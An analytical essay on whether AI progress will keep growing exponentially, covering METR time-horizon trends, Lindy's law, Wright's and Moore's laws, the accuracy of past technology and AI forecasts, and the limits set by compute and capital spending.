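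Changing the definition of the horizon can have as much effect as changing the curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, whose success rate also falls as tasks get longer. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. METR has put little emphasis on the human success rates, and it explained in its January note that people often failed for reasons unrelated to task difficulty, so the faster figure may partly reflect testers who gave up.

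### Weak points in METR's series

The fits disagree because there is so little data where a bend would appear. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing sweeping conclusions about AI from just 14 samples. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and at none lasting two to four hours. METR's fitted curve smoothed out this drop and gave the model a horizon of 59 minutes.

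The published intervals are correspondingly wide. For Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top is about eleven times the bottom, a gap equal to 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The January note treats it as unknown whether the true figure is nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. These errors affect the trend less than they affect single models, because every model attempts the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise all the horizons together. But a bend would appear as a difference between the newest models and the older ones, and the longest tasks affect mainly the newest, so errors on those tasks could hide or mimic a bend.

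METR also knows least about how long the longest tasks take. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only 96 of the 162 tasks in the two main parts of the suite were timed with people who completed them. METR's staff estimated the rest. A statistician who works with METR said that about five of the thirty longest tasks had been timed this way. In its March analysis, METR found that 80% of the staff estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. With data that noisy, the longest listed times are probably overestimates, which inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

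These errors could hide the start of a bend in the curve or create a false one, but they are much too small to account for the overall rise. Reducing the horizon by 60% removes only 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress, and the horizon has doubled about eight times since GPT-4. Growth also sped up after models passed the easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, when a slowdown would have been natural.

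Even if the time horizon follows an S-curve, the location of the inflection point depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Suppose the time horizon will eventually level off at 1,000 hours. If it follows a logistic curve in hours, the inflection point comes at 500 hours. If its logarithm follows a logistic curve that starts from one second, the inflection point comes at the geometric midpoint, about 32 minutes, which is almost ten doublings lower. The Wharton sigmoid uses hours, and the levelling curve in the table above uses the logarithm. If Lewis is right that ability has no natural scale, whether AI has passed its inflection point depends on which axis is chosen. The ceiling is the same on either axis, so it is a better thing for forecasters to debate.

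### Trends in other kinds of work

Extending METR's trend line also assumes that other kinds of work will follow the same trend. Using the same method, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. In a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between price, which is a rough guide to a job's length, and how often OpenAI's model succeeded. In its original paper, METR also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software, so a task's length depends on who does it.

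A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if horizons for visual tasks grow at the same rate, they will reach today's level for programming in a little over two years. METR found similar exponential growth in most of the fields it checked. It also found no sign that progress on its messier tasks was levelling off, although it had few tasks as messy as ordinary work.

*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI has since published, gives figures for the company's own research. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These results are far below METR's chart, where a model had a horizon of at least 16 hours by May, but growth may still be fast. In both months, success dropped by about ten percentage points when tasks became twice as long. If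 that pattern holds for longer tasks, October's agents would complete 8-to-16-hour tasks about as often as March's completed two-to-four-hour ones. The task length at a given success rate would then have grown fourfold in seven months, doubling every three and a half months.

This estimate rests on two bands of task length and on OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as success. It also applies to tasks at which the agents usually fail. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The slower growth Naam reports is for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Both can be true if agents' occasional success on long tasks is improving faster than their reliability on short ones. A company that needs dependable work could see progress slow while METR's 50% line kept rising.

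### Forecasts that levelled off too early, and one that didn't

Alexander's other two examples come from official forecasters. He gives second place to the "World Energy Organization", but the initials on his chart, WEO, stand for the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). In edition after edition, the IEA showed the amount of new solar power installed each year staying roughly flat. The world added about 17 GW in 2010, about 100 GW in 2017 and more than 400 GW in 2024, a doubling roughly every three years. The agency's main scenario in 2010 implied a total of about 180 GW by 2024. The world reached that total around the beginning of 2015 and had about ten times as much by the end of 2024.

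The IEA's defence resembles the Wharton team's. The agency says these projections are scenarios that show where current and announced policies would lead, rather than forecasts. But solar policy depended on solar prices. Each doubling of the total number of panels produced cut their price by about a fifth, and lower prices led governments and companies to buy more. A scenario with fixed policies left out the effect of falling prices on policy.

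United Nations demographers made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. In 2019 they expected South Korean women to have about 1.1 children each in the early 2020s. The rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, then rose slightly to 0.75 in 2024. Their method assumes that after a long decline fertility stops falling and slowly rises, because it had done so in several European countries. Those countries were a reasonable reference class, but South Korea did not follow their pattern.

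Some forecasters have correctly predicted a plateau. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. His method assumed that cumulative production follows an S-curve, with yearly production highest at the inflection point. The country had pumped about 52 billion barrels by 1956 and output was still rising, so the bend was not yet visible in the production figures. Hubbert took the curve's ceiling from geologists' estimates of how much oil the ground would yield in total. A ceiling of 150 billion barrels put the peak at about 1965, and raising it by a third, to 200 billion, delayed the peak by only five years, to about 1970.

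The same method failed elsewhere. Hubbert expected world production to peak in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world produced more than twice that in 2000 and output kept growing. Even in the United States, shale drilling lifted production above the 1970 record in 2018 by reaching oil that the old estimates had left out. For AI, the equivalent of the geologists' estimate of recoverable oil would be an estimate of the longest task that models could complete with all the computing power and data developers are likely to obtain. Nobody has a reliable one, and a new training method could make any such estimate obsolete, as shale drilling did for oil.

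## Forecasting a trend without knowing its cause

Hubbert could predict when American oil production would peak because geologists had estimated how much oil there was. A forecaster who has no such estimate for AI, and no theory of why it improves, can still consider how long the trend has lasted, or how accurate forecasts have been when they extended the trends of other technologies.

### Lindy's law and the Berlin Wall

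Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last for about as long as it already has. It is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians guessed that a two-year-old show would run for two more years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a mathematical argument for the rule in *Nature* in 1993. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes his account of thinking of it on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Nothing was special about the date of his visit, so he reasoned that he had an even chance of seeing the Wall during the middle half of its life. In that case, it would stand for between another two years and eight months, if three quarters of its life were over, and another 24 years, if only a quarter were. The Wall came down twenty years later, within that range.

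The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a process lasts $T$ years in total and someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is $t$ years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, $t/T$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process will last more than $y$ further years if $T$ is greater than $t+y$, which happens when that fraction is below $t/(t+y)$. The chance of this is therefore

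$$P(\text{more than } y \text{ further years}) = \frac{t}{t+y}$$

When $y$ equals $t$ the chance is one half, so the median remaining life is the present age. The mean is infinite, because the chance of a very long remaining life falls too slowly as $y$ grows. If remaining lives are capped at a thousand years, a seven-year-old process has about 35 years left on average. With a cap of a million years the average is about 83 years, and it keeps rising as the cap is raised.

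Alexander recommends this rule for trends that nobody understands. In Astral Codex Ten he imagines walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If the sign gives 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If it gives ten minutes, an eruption within the hour seems likely (the formula puts it at 86%). He then treats AI the same way. People usually date the present era of ever larger models from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is

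$$1 - \frac{7}{7+2} \approx 22\%$$

Alexander writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. Gott's usual 95% range for how much longer a seven-year-old trend will last is nine weeks to 273 years.

The 22% also depends on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, when a summer workshop gave the field its name | 70 years | 3% |
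| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, the usual date for the present era | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when METR's and Epoch's series sped up | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander's wording favours the last row. He says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should be the time since its last change. The most recent clear change was in 2024, so on that reading there is an even chance that the pace of AI progress will change by 2028. The 2024 change was an acceleration, but the rule doesn't predict whether the next one will speed progress up or slow it down.

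### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves accepts Gott's formula for something whose age is unknown. Someone who finds a timer ticking, with no idea when it started, should think it equally likely to be at any point in its run. But once they learn its age, the forecast depends on what they already believed about how long such things last, not on the randomness of when they found it. Learning the age rules out every total duration shorter than that age and leaves the relative probabilities of the longer ones unchanged.

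Caves illustrates the mistake with a woman turning 50. Gott's formula gives her an even chance of living past 100 and one chance in three of living past 150. A particular 60-year-old does not have an even chance of reaching 120, even though about half the people in a crowd are in the first half of their lives.

In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were more than ten years old. Caves would pay $2,000 if the dog lived to twice its age, and Gott would pay $1,000 if it did not. By Gott's formula, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 overall. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. Caves (2008) reports that all six dogs had died by then, and none had lived long enough for Gott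 to win.

Caves also showed that, once the age is known, the formula is right only if the probability density assigned beforehand to a total lifetime $T$ is proportional to $1/T^2$, which singles out no length of time as typical. He concludes that Gott's rule is the best available guide when a process has no identifiable time scale and should not be used otherwise. The rule would not apply to Alexander's geyser if the visitor knew anything about geysers. Old Faithful in Yellowstone usually erupts at intervals of an hour or more, so ten minutes after an eruption the next one is usually at least 50 minutes away, yet the formula gives an even chance that it will come within another ten minutes.

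There is a more natural way to reach the same formula, and it shows when the rule might suit a trend. Suppose the trend has a constant but unknown risk $\lambda$ of ending in each year, perhaps from a war or a financial crash. The chance of surviving $t$ years is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. If every value of $\lambda$ seems equally plausible beforehand, the chance that a trend of age $t$ survives another $y$ years is

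$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t+y)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t}{t+y}$$

In this calculation, a long record is evidence that the trend's yearly risk of ending was low all along, but it doesn't lower that risk. Assuming constant risk is reasonable for outside shocks. The assumption fails when growth itself uses up something limited, because the risk then rises as the trend ages.

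AI has identifiable time scales. Developers plan data centres a few years ahead, and the available money and electricity limit how long they can keep expanding at the present rate. By Caves's standard, forecasters should use this information before they use the trend's age.

### Meeting a trend at a random moment

Another objection is that people do not come across trends at random. They notice a trend because it has been fast, and argue about it once the quantity has become large. If people notice a trend only in the second half of its life, the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from a half to one, and its median remaining life is a third of its current age instead of its full current age. For a seven-year-old trend, that median is two years and four months, and the chance that the trend ends within two years doubles to 44%.

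The bias could also run the other way. Investors and journalists look for trends that are just taking off, and someone who notices most trends before their halfway point will usually underestimate how much longer those trends will last. But public attention to AI has grown along with its abilities, so the pessimistic version seems closer to the truth. Fast growth may also have been partly luck, in which case it would tend to slow even if the underlying process had not changed.

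Alexander defends the rule only as a default. He says the best method is to understand the process, and he wants people who expect an early plateau either to produce a model or to explain why they reject Lindy's law. This is fair, because someone who is confident that AI progress will stop within a year is assigning that outcome a much higher probability than the 12.5% the rule gives for a seven-year-old trend, and should have a reason. But the same person could choose 2024 as the starting date and get 33%, or assume that people notice trends late and get 25%, without knowing anything about AI. Because the default varies so much with these choices, it does little to resolve disagreements between people who choose different starting dates.

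The rule also does poorly on the historical cases. By 1931 the record height of buildings had been rising for 31 years, so the rule gives a 3% chance that the rise would stop within a year, and it did stop. Explosives had improved slowly for about a thousand years by 1935, so the rule gives a 1% chance of a break within ten years. But these cases came up in the debate because their trends broke, so a fair test needs a larger set of technologies.

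### Moore's law and Wright's law

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues assembled between 10 and 39 years of yearly cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. For each technology, they fitted a formula to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what followed. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to data the forecaster has already seen.

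They compared six formulas, of which two matter most here. Moore's law, in the general form they used, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$C = C_0 e^{-mt}$$

Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. If $x$ is that total,

$$C = B x^{-w}$$

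Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind. Nagy and his co-authors explain that the two are hard to separate because total production had grown roughly exponentially, as $e^{gt}$, in almost every case. Substituting this into Wright's law gives a cost that falls exponentially with time, at the rate $m = wg$. For instance, if total production doubles every three years, a cost that falls by 10% a year also falls by 27% with each doubling.

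The laws give different forecasts when production starts growing faster or slower. If companies halved the growth rate of production, Wright's law would predict slower progress, while Moore's law would predict the same progress as before. Anyone who extends a graph of AI ability over time is using something like Moore's law and assuming that the effort behind AI progress will keep growing as it has.

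Agreement between the two laws is also weaker support than it looks. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), a later test of the same two laws, found that when one predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Two extrapolations from the same past growth will tend to fail together, which is a reason not to count the METR and Epoch trends as two independent forecasts.

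One of the six formulas combined time and total production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a formula with too many adjustable parts matches random variation in the data. The two-part curve in the Wharton paper could have the same problem.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, went on to ask how wrong such forecasts usually are. They treat the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

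$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In a random walk with drift, the value changes each year by an average amount $\mu$ (the drift) plus a random shock $n_t$. A bad year permanently shifts the level from which later progress starts, whereas under an ordinary fitted trend line, the data would soon return to the line. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is therefore the latest value plus $\tau$ times the average yearly change.

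If $K$ is the typical size of the yearly shocks, estimated from the last $m$ yearly changes, the average squared error of the forecast is

$$K^2 \cdot \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ in the bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the drift. An error in the yearly rate is repeated every year, so it matters more the further ahead the forecast goes, but a longer record reduces the error. The fraction in front allows for the difficulty of estimating $K$ from few data.

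The table gives the typical error when $K$ is 0.15, roughly the value for solar panels. An entry of 2 means the true cost is typically about twice or half the forecast.

| Length of record | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.0 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 10 years | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 33 years | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 forecasts covering 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast's time horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a correction for this clustering and chose its strength to match the observed errors.

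Solar panels show how much the correction matters. A panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after 33 years in which the price had fallen by about 10% a year. Extending that trend to 2030 gives a central forecast of 15 cents. The simple formula gives a chance of between 1 and 2% that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013, and the correction raises that to about 5%. The corrected 95% range for 2030 runs from 2 cents to $1.18. By the end of 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly 10 cents a watt, well below the central forecast of 27 cents for that year but inside the range.

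The same formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in METR's trend. The time horizon doubled about twice a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about three and a half times in the year after that, so suppose that the typical yearly shock is one doubling. With seven years of data, the typical error of a three-year forecast is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6}{4}\left(3 + \frac{9}{7}\right)} \approx 2.5 \text{ doublings}$$

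or a factor of nearly six in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that is ten months of progress. Over five years the error grows to 3.6 doublings, a factor of twelve. These figures leave out clustering and the measurement problems at the top of METR's chart, so they are probably too small. Even so, the uncertainty in dates is modest compared with the disagreement between people who expect very capable AI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050. An argument for the later date has to be that the process will change, since ordinary noise in the trend would not delay it by so much.

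### What the samples leave out

These studies give good reason to trust extrapolation somewhat, but mainly for technologies like the ones in their data. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures and the product stayed comparable throughout. An invention that companies gave up after five years could not qualify. The data are also nearly all costs, so they don't cover measures such as Concorde's speed or the height of the tallest building. A product's cost can keep falling long after customers have stopped paying for better performance.

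Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further, from 66 technologies to 53, by dropping those whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol and American nuclear electricity. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement over the whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The results may therefore leave out some technologies whose costs fell at first and then stopped falling, for which extending the early trend would have produced a wrong forecast. Even in the remaining sample, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than eleven years ahead.

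Other cost forecasts have been too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison of expert opinion with Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods predicted smaller cost reductions than occurred. Experts have also erred the other way, as when they underestimated the cost of American reactors. Because forecasts have erred in both directions, no general correction would make an extrapolated trend more accurate.

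AI test scores also lack a fixed unit such as dollars per watt. Once a test becomes well known, developers can train their models to do well on it, so a forecast of scores can prove correct even if the models don't improve as much at other work.

### How recent AI forecasts have fared

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. An AI reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' skill at predicting politics and economics gave them no special advantage here, and the experts' knowledge of the field helped only somewhat.

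Forecasts made by people closer to the industry have missed in both directions. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it has graded since 2018. That record is useful because the predictions were published in advance, although the report grades its own predictions. A 48% success rate would be poor for safe predictions but impressive for surprising ones, so it is hard to interpret when the predictions come without probabilities.

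In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that AI revenue would keep doubling every six months and projected that a single company would reach a rate of $100 billion a year in about mid-2026. A forum scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rated revenue as meaningfully behind this forecast, with Anthropic at about $20 billion in the spring and OpenAI at $25 billion or more. In August, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If revenue doubled every six months, it would grow from $65 billion to $100 billion in less than four months. Revenue was still behind the forecast, but by much less than the spring figures suggested.

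One closely watched forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding work and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the progress predicted for the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take about 49 months, ending in mid-2029.

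The figure depends on how the individual predictions are combined. According to the longer discussion of the same grades, methods that first group predictions by category give between 58 and 66%. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and the median prediction is at 84%. The forecasters preferred the lower figures. In a reply to a reader, however, the AI Futures Project said that one of the grades was arguably too harsh, because the scenario had overstated how much AI was already helping programmers at the start of 2025. Part of the apparent shortfall therefore came from a wrong starting point rather than slow progress.

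By November 2026 the group thought that AI was ahead of the scenario in one respect. METR had investigated Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration there. If METR is right, the group wrote in a response quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, AI is already speeding up AI research by as much as it does in the scenario five months later. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below half, and complained that most of the evidence had been available for months.

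The 65% grade still stands, because it covered many predictions about 2025, while the November comparison covers one quantity, mostly at one company, that METR could estimate only roughly. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's own contribution is smaller and the five-month lead may disappear. A forecaster's median also changed by three years after one report, which shows how loosely the earlier evidence had constrained the date.

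Naam's own grading of *AI 2027* is much harsher. Using figures from inside the companies, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. By his estimate, the scenario's task lengths are more than a hundred times as long. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because an expert on a project might finish the same work up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR times. Even a tenfold difference in human speed would leave a tenfold gap unexplained. *AI 2027* had warned that real work might lag behind such measurements.

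## Inputs and limits: when a trend has reason to continue

Judging whether growth will last requires knowing what drives it, whether that driver can itself keep growing, how far off the nearest limit is, whether anyone will pay to approach that limit, and whether a successor method is in sight. A trend's age and the accuracy of past forecasts don't explain why it has been rising.

For jet aircraft in 1965, most of the answers gave little reason to expect the trend to continue. Skyscrapers in 1931 were far from their engineering limit but much closer to their financial one. Forecasters can seldom use the answers to date the end of a trend, but they can use them to decide what to watch besides the trend line.

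### The effort behind Moore's law

In its best-known form, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for roughly half a century, so people who trust trends often cite it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research each doubling had required. They split growth into two parts:

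$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay isn't counted as more research. By this measure, doubling chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution fell by about 6.8% a year, and growth stayed steady only because companies kept adding researchers. If research productivity had been constant, a fixed number of researchers could have sustained exponential growth indefinitely.

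Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, and each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. If the industry had kept its 1971 number of researchers, and difficulty depended only on the density already reached, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the one before. Only about ten doublings would have fitted into those 43 years, making chips roughly a thousand times denser instead of three million times. A graph of chip density doesn't show this growing research effort, because it looks the same whether progress is easy or companies are spending ever more to keep it going.

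Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields. In the American economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. They suggest that productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors partly because the rapid growth in research effort used up the easier ideas sooner. Falling research productivity therefore means that a trend depends on growing research effort, not that it is about to break.

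Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether ideas are getting harder to find. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already has. It would be strange if that took no more work than the first doubling. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't justify extending an exponential trend, because the forecast is right only if the next doubling happens on schedule, however many transistors it adds.

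Thorstad considers such growth in effort unsustainable, and notes that most forecasters thought Moore's law either had ended or would end in the 2020s. A related trend ended in about 2005, when processors stopped getting much faster because they overheated. Chipmakers found another way to make computing cheaper by running many calculations side by side, which suits AI very well. The important measure for an AI developer is how much computing a dollar buys, and AI chips have historically improved on it by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

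### What AI progress runs on

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, treats computing power (compute) as the main driver of AI progress. Better algorithms and more data matter mostly because they let developers make good use of more compute. If the trend continues, the largest models of 2030 will need about a thousand times the training compute of the largest in 2025. The report finds no compelling reason why growth must stop before then. It lists the most likely causes of a slowdown as a loss of confidence among investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or electricity.

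Much of the money comes from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own many of the world's largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that their capital spending has grown by about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out.

| Input | Recent growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest language models | about 5 times | Epoch AI |
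| Computing power of new AI chips | about 2.5 times | Epoch AI |
| Electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres | about 3 times | Epoch AI |
| Size of training datasets | 2.7 times | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3 times (estimates run from 2.5 to 10) | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Capital spending by the five companies | 1.7 times | Epoch AI |

These rates cannot all continue for long. If spending grows 1.7 times a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing, the supply of new computing power should grow about 2.2 times a year, close to the 2.5 that Epoch measures. Training runs have grown fivefold a year, which is possible only because each one takes a larger share of the world's chips. *AI in 2030* estimated that a leading training run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity, and expected capacity to grow 2.3 times a year. If capacity grew at that rate and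 runs kept growing fivefold, a single run would need every AI chip in the world in less than five years.

The leading AI companies are using up the same kind of slack. Josh You, who wrote Epoch's analysis of who uses AI chips, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A graph of their compute would show steady exponential growth until then, but afterwards they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

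Growth in the supply of computing capacity already shows some sign of slowing. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but cannot distinguish them from chance, or from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Companies are also getting more out of their hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

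Larger projects also take longer to build. xAI built Colossus, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. A data centre ten times larger would draw more than a gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the usual construction time for a site that size as one to three years. Meta's largest planned site will take four or five years. Fivefold annual growth leaves only about 17 months for each tenfold increase. Developers can start the next site before they finish the last, but then they must commit the money before they know how good the last site's models are.

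Epoch's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the first constraint and chip manufacturing the next. The largest run that Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$. The projected limit for 2030 is about 400 times higher, a gap that fivefold annual growth would close in less than four years.

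Data is harder to assess. High-quality text written by people is running short, but developers can have models generate practice problems and solutions and train on those that are verified as correct. This works best in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic about both compute and data. It expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that an increase like that of the six years since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years, without a comparable supply of new text.

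### Where the spending trend leads

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned after their first-quarter results to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, on the Financial Times' count. That was 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before. Four more years at that rate would take annual spending to

$$\$725\text{ billion} \times 1.77^4 \approx \$7.1\text{ trillion}$$

in 2030, about 6% of what the world economy now produces. The whole world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to railways, so four companies would be responsible for nearly a quarter of all investment. Another four years would take them to about $70 trillion, more than half of present world output. Growth in spending has to slow well before that.

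The length of the record matters here, as it did for buildings. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), using a narrower count, reports that the same four companies spent $359 billion in 2025, up from $31 billion a decade earlier. At that growth rate, about 28% a year, $725 billion would grow to about $1.9 trillion in 2030.

A nearer limit is the companies' own income. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch analysis in which spending by the five large data-centre owners grows by 70% a year, the cash from their businesses grows by 23%, and spending overtakes cash in about the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in cash over twelve months, 30% more than a year earlier, but that capital spending left it with $1.2 billion, down from about $26 billion.

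Companies can pass this point by borrowing or selling shares, and Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares. But if spending and cash flow both start from $725 billion in 2026 and keep to those growth rates, the gap between them is about $340 billion in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028. If outside investors didn't cover the gap, spending could still grow by 23% a year, reaching about $1.7 trillion in 2030, but extrapolating the spending trend from 2026 would give four times as much.

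AI could keep improving even if spending on compute stopped growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year and spending then stays flat. The same money buys 30% more computing each year than the year before, so if the old chips keep running, the stock grows to about six times its size in four years, compared with 81 times if it kept tripling annually.

How much flat spending would slow gains in AI ability depends on algorithms. Suppose Epoch's index rises with the logarithm of training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that it gains 14 points a year when compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold. If compute growth drops to 1.6-fold, the rate under flat spending, and algorithms keep improving as fast as before, the index still gains about eight points a year. But researchers need compute to test ideas, so algorithmic progress would probably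 slow too. If it slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, the index would gain about four points a year. The index gained about six a year before reasoning models, so an end to spending growth would be a severe slowdown by recent standards but would still leave AI improving at roughly the pace of 2023.

Revenue could postpone all this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual rate of revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If the report that Anthropic's revenue passed an annual rate of $65 billion in July is right, its revenue more than covers that spending. Developers of very tall office buildings never had comparable demand for the extra floors. But some of the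 revenue pays for running existing models, and if customers become content with those, the case for a larger training run weakens even while sales are still rising.

### What happened after scaling was supposed to end

In June 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who ran AI Snake Oil, published "AI Scaling Myths", which disputed the popular expectation that developers could keep improving AI by making models larger. For a while, events seemed to support them. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that this seemed to confirm headlines declaring scaling dead, though many people in the industry blamed temporary obstacles, such as the time it takes to build data centres.

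AI kept improving anyway, because developers had also found ways to use compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining and for letting models reason longer before they answer. After GPT-5, the top score on Epoch's index kept rising, slightly faster than its earlier trend. Some people had wrongly expected pretraining alone to sustain progress, and others mistook a pause in pretraining for a plateau in AI.

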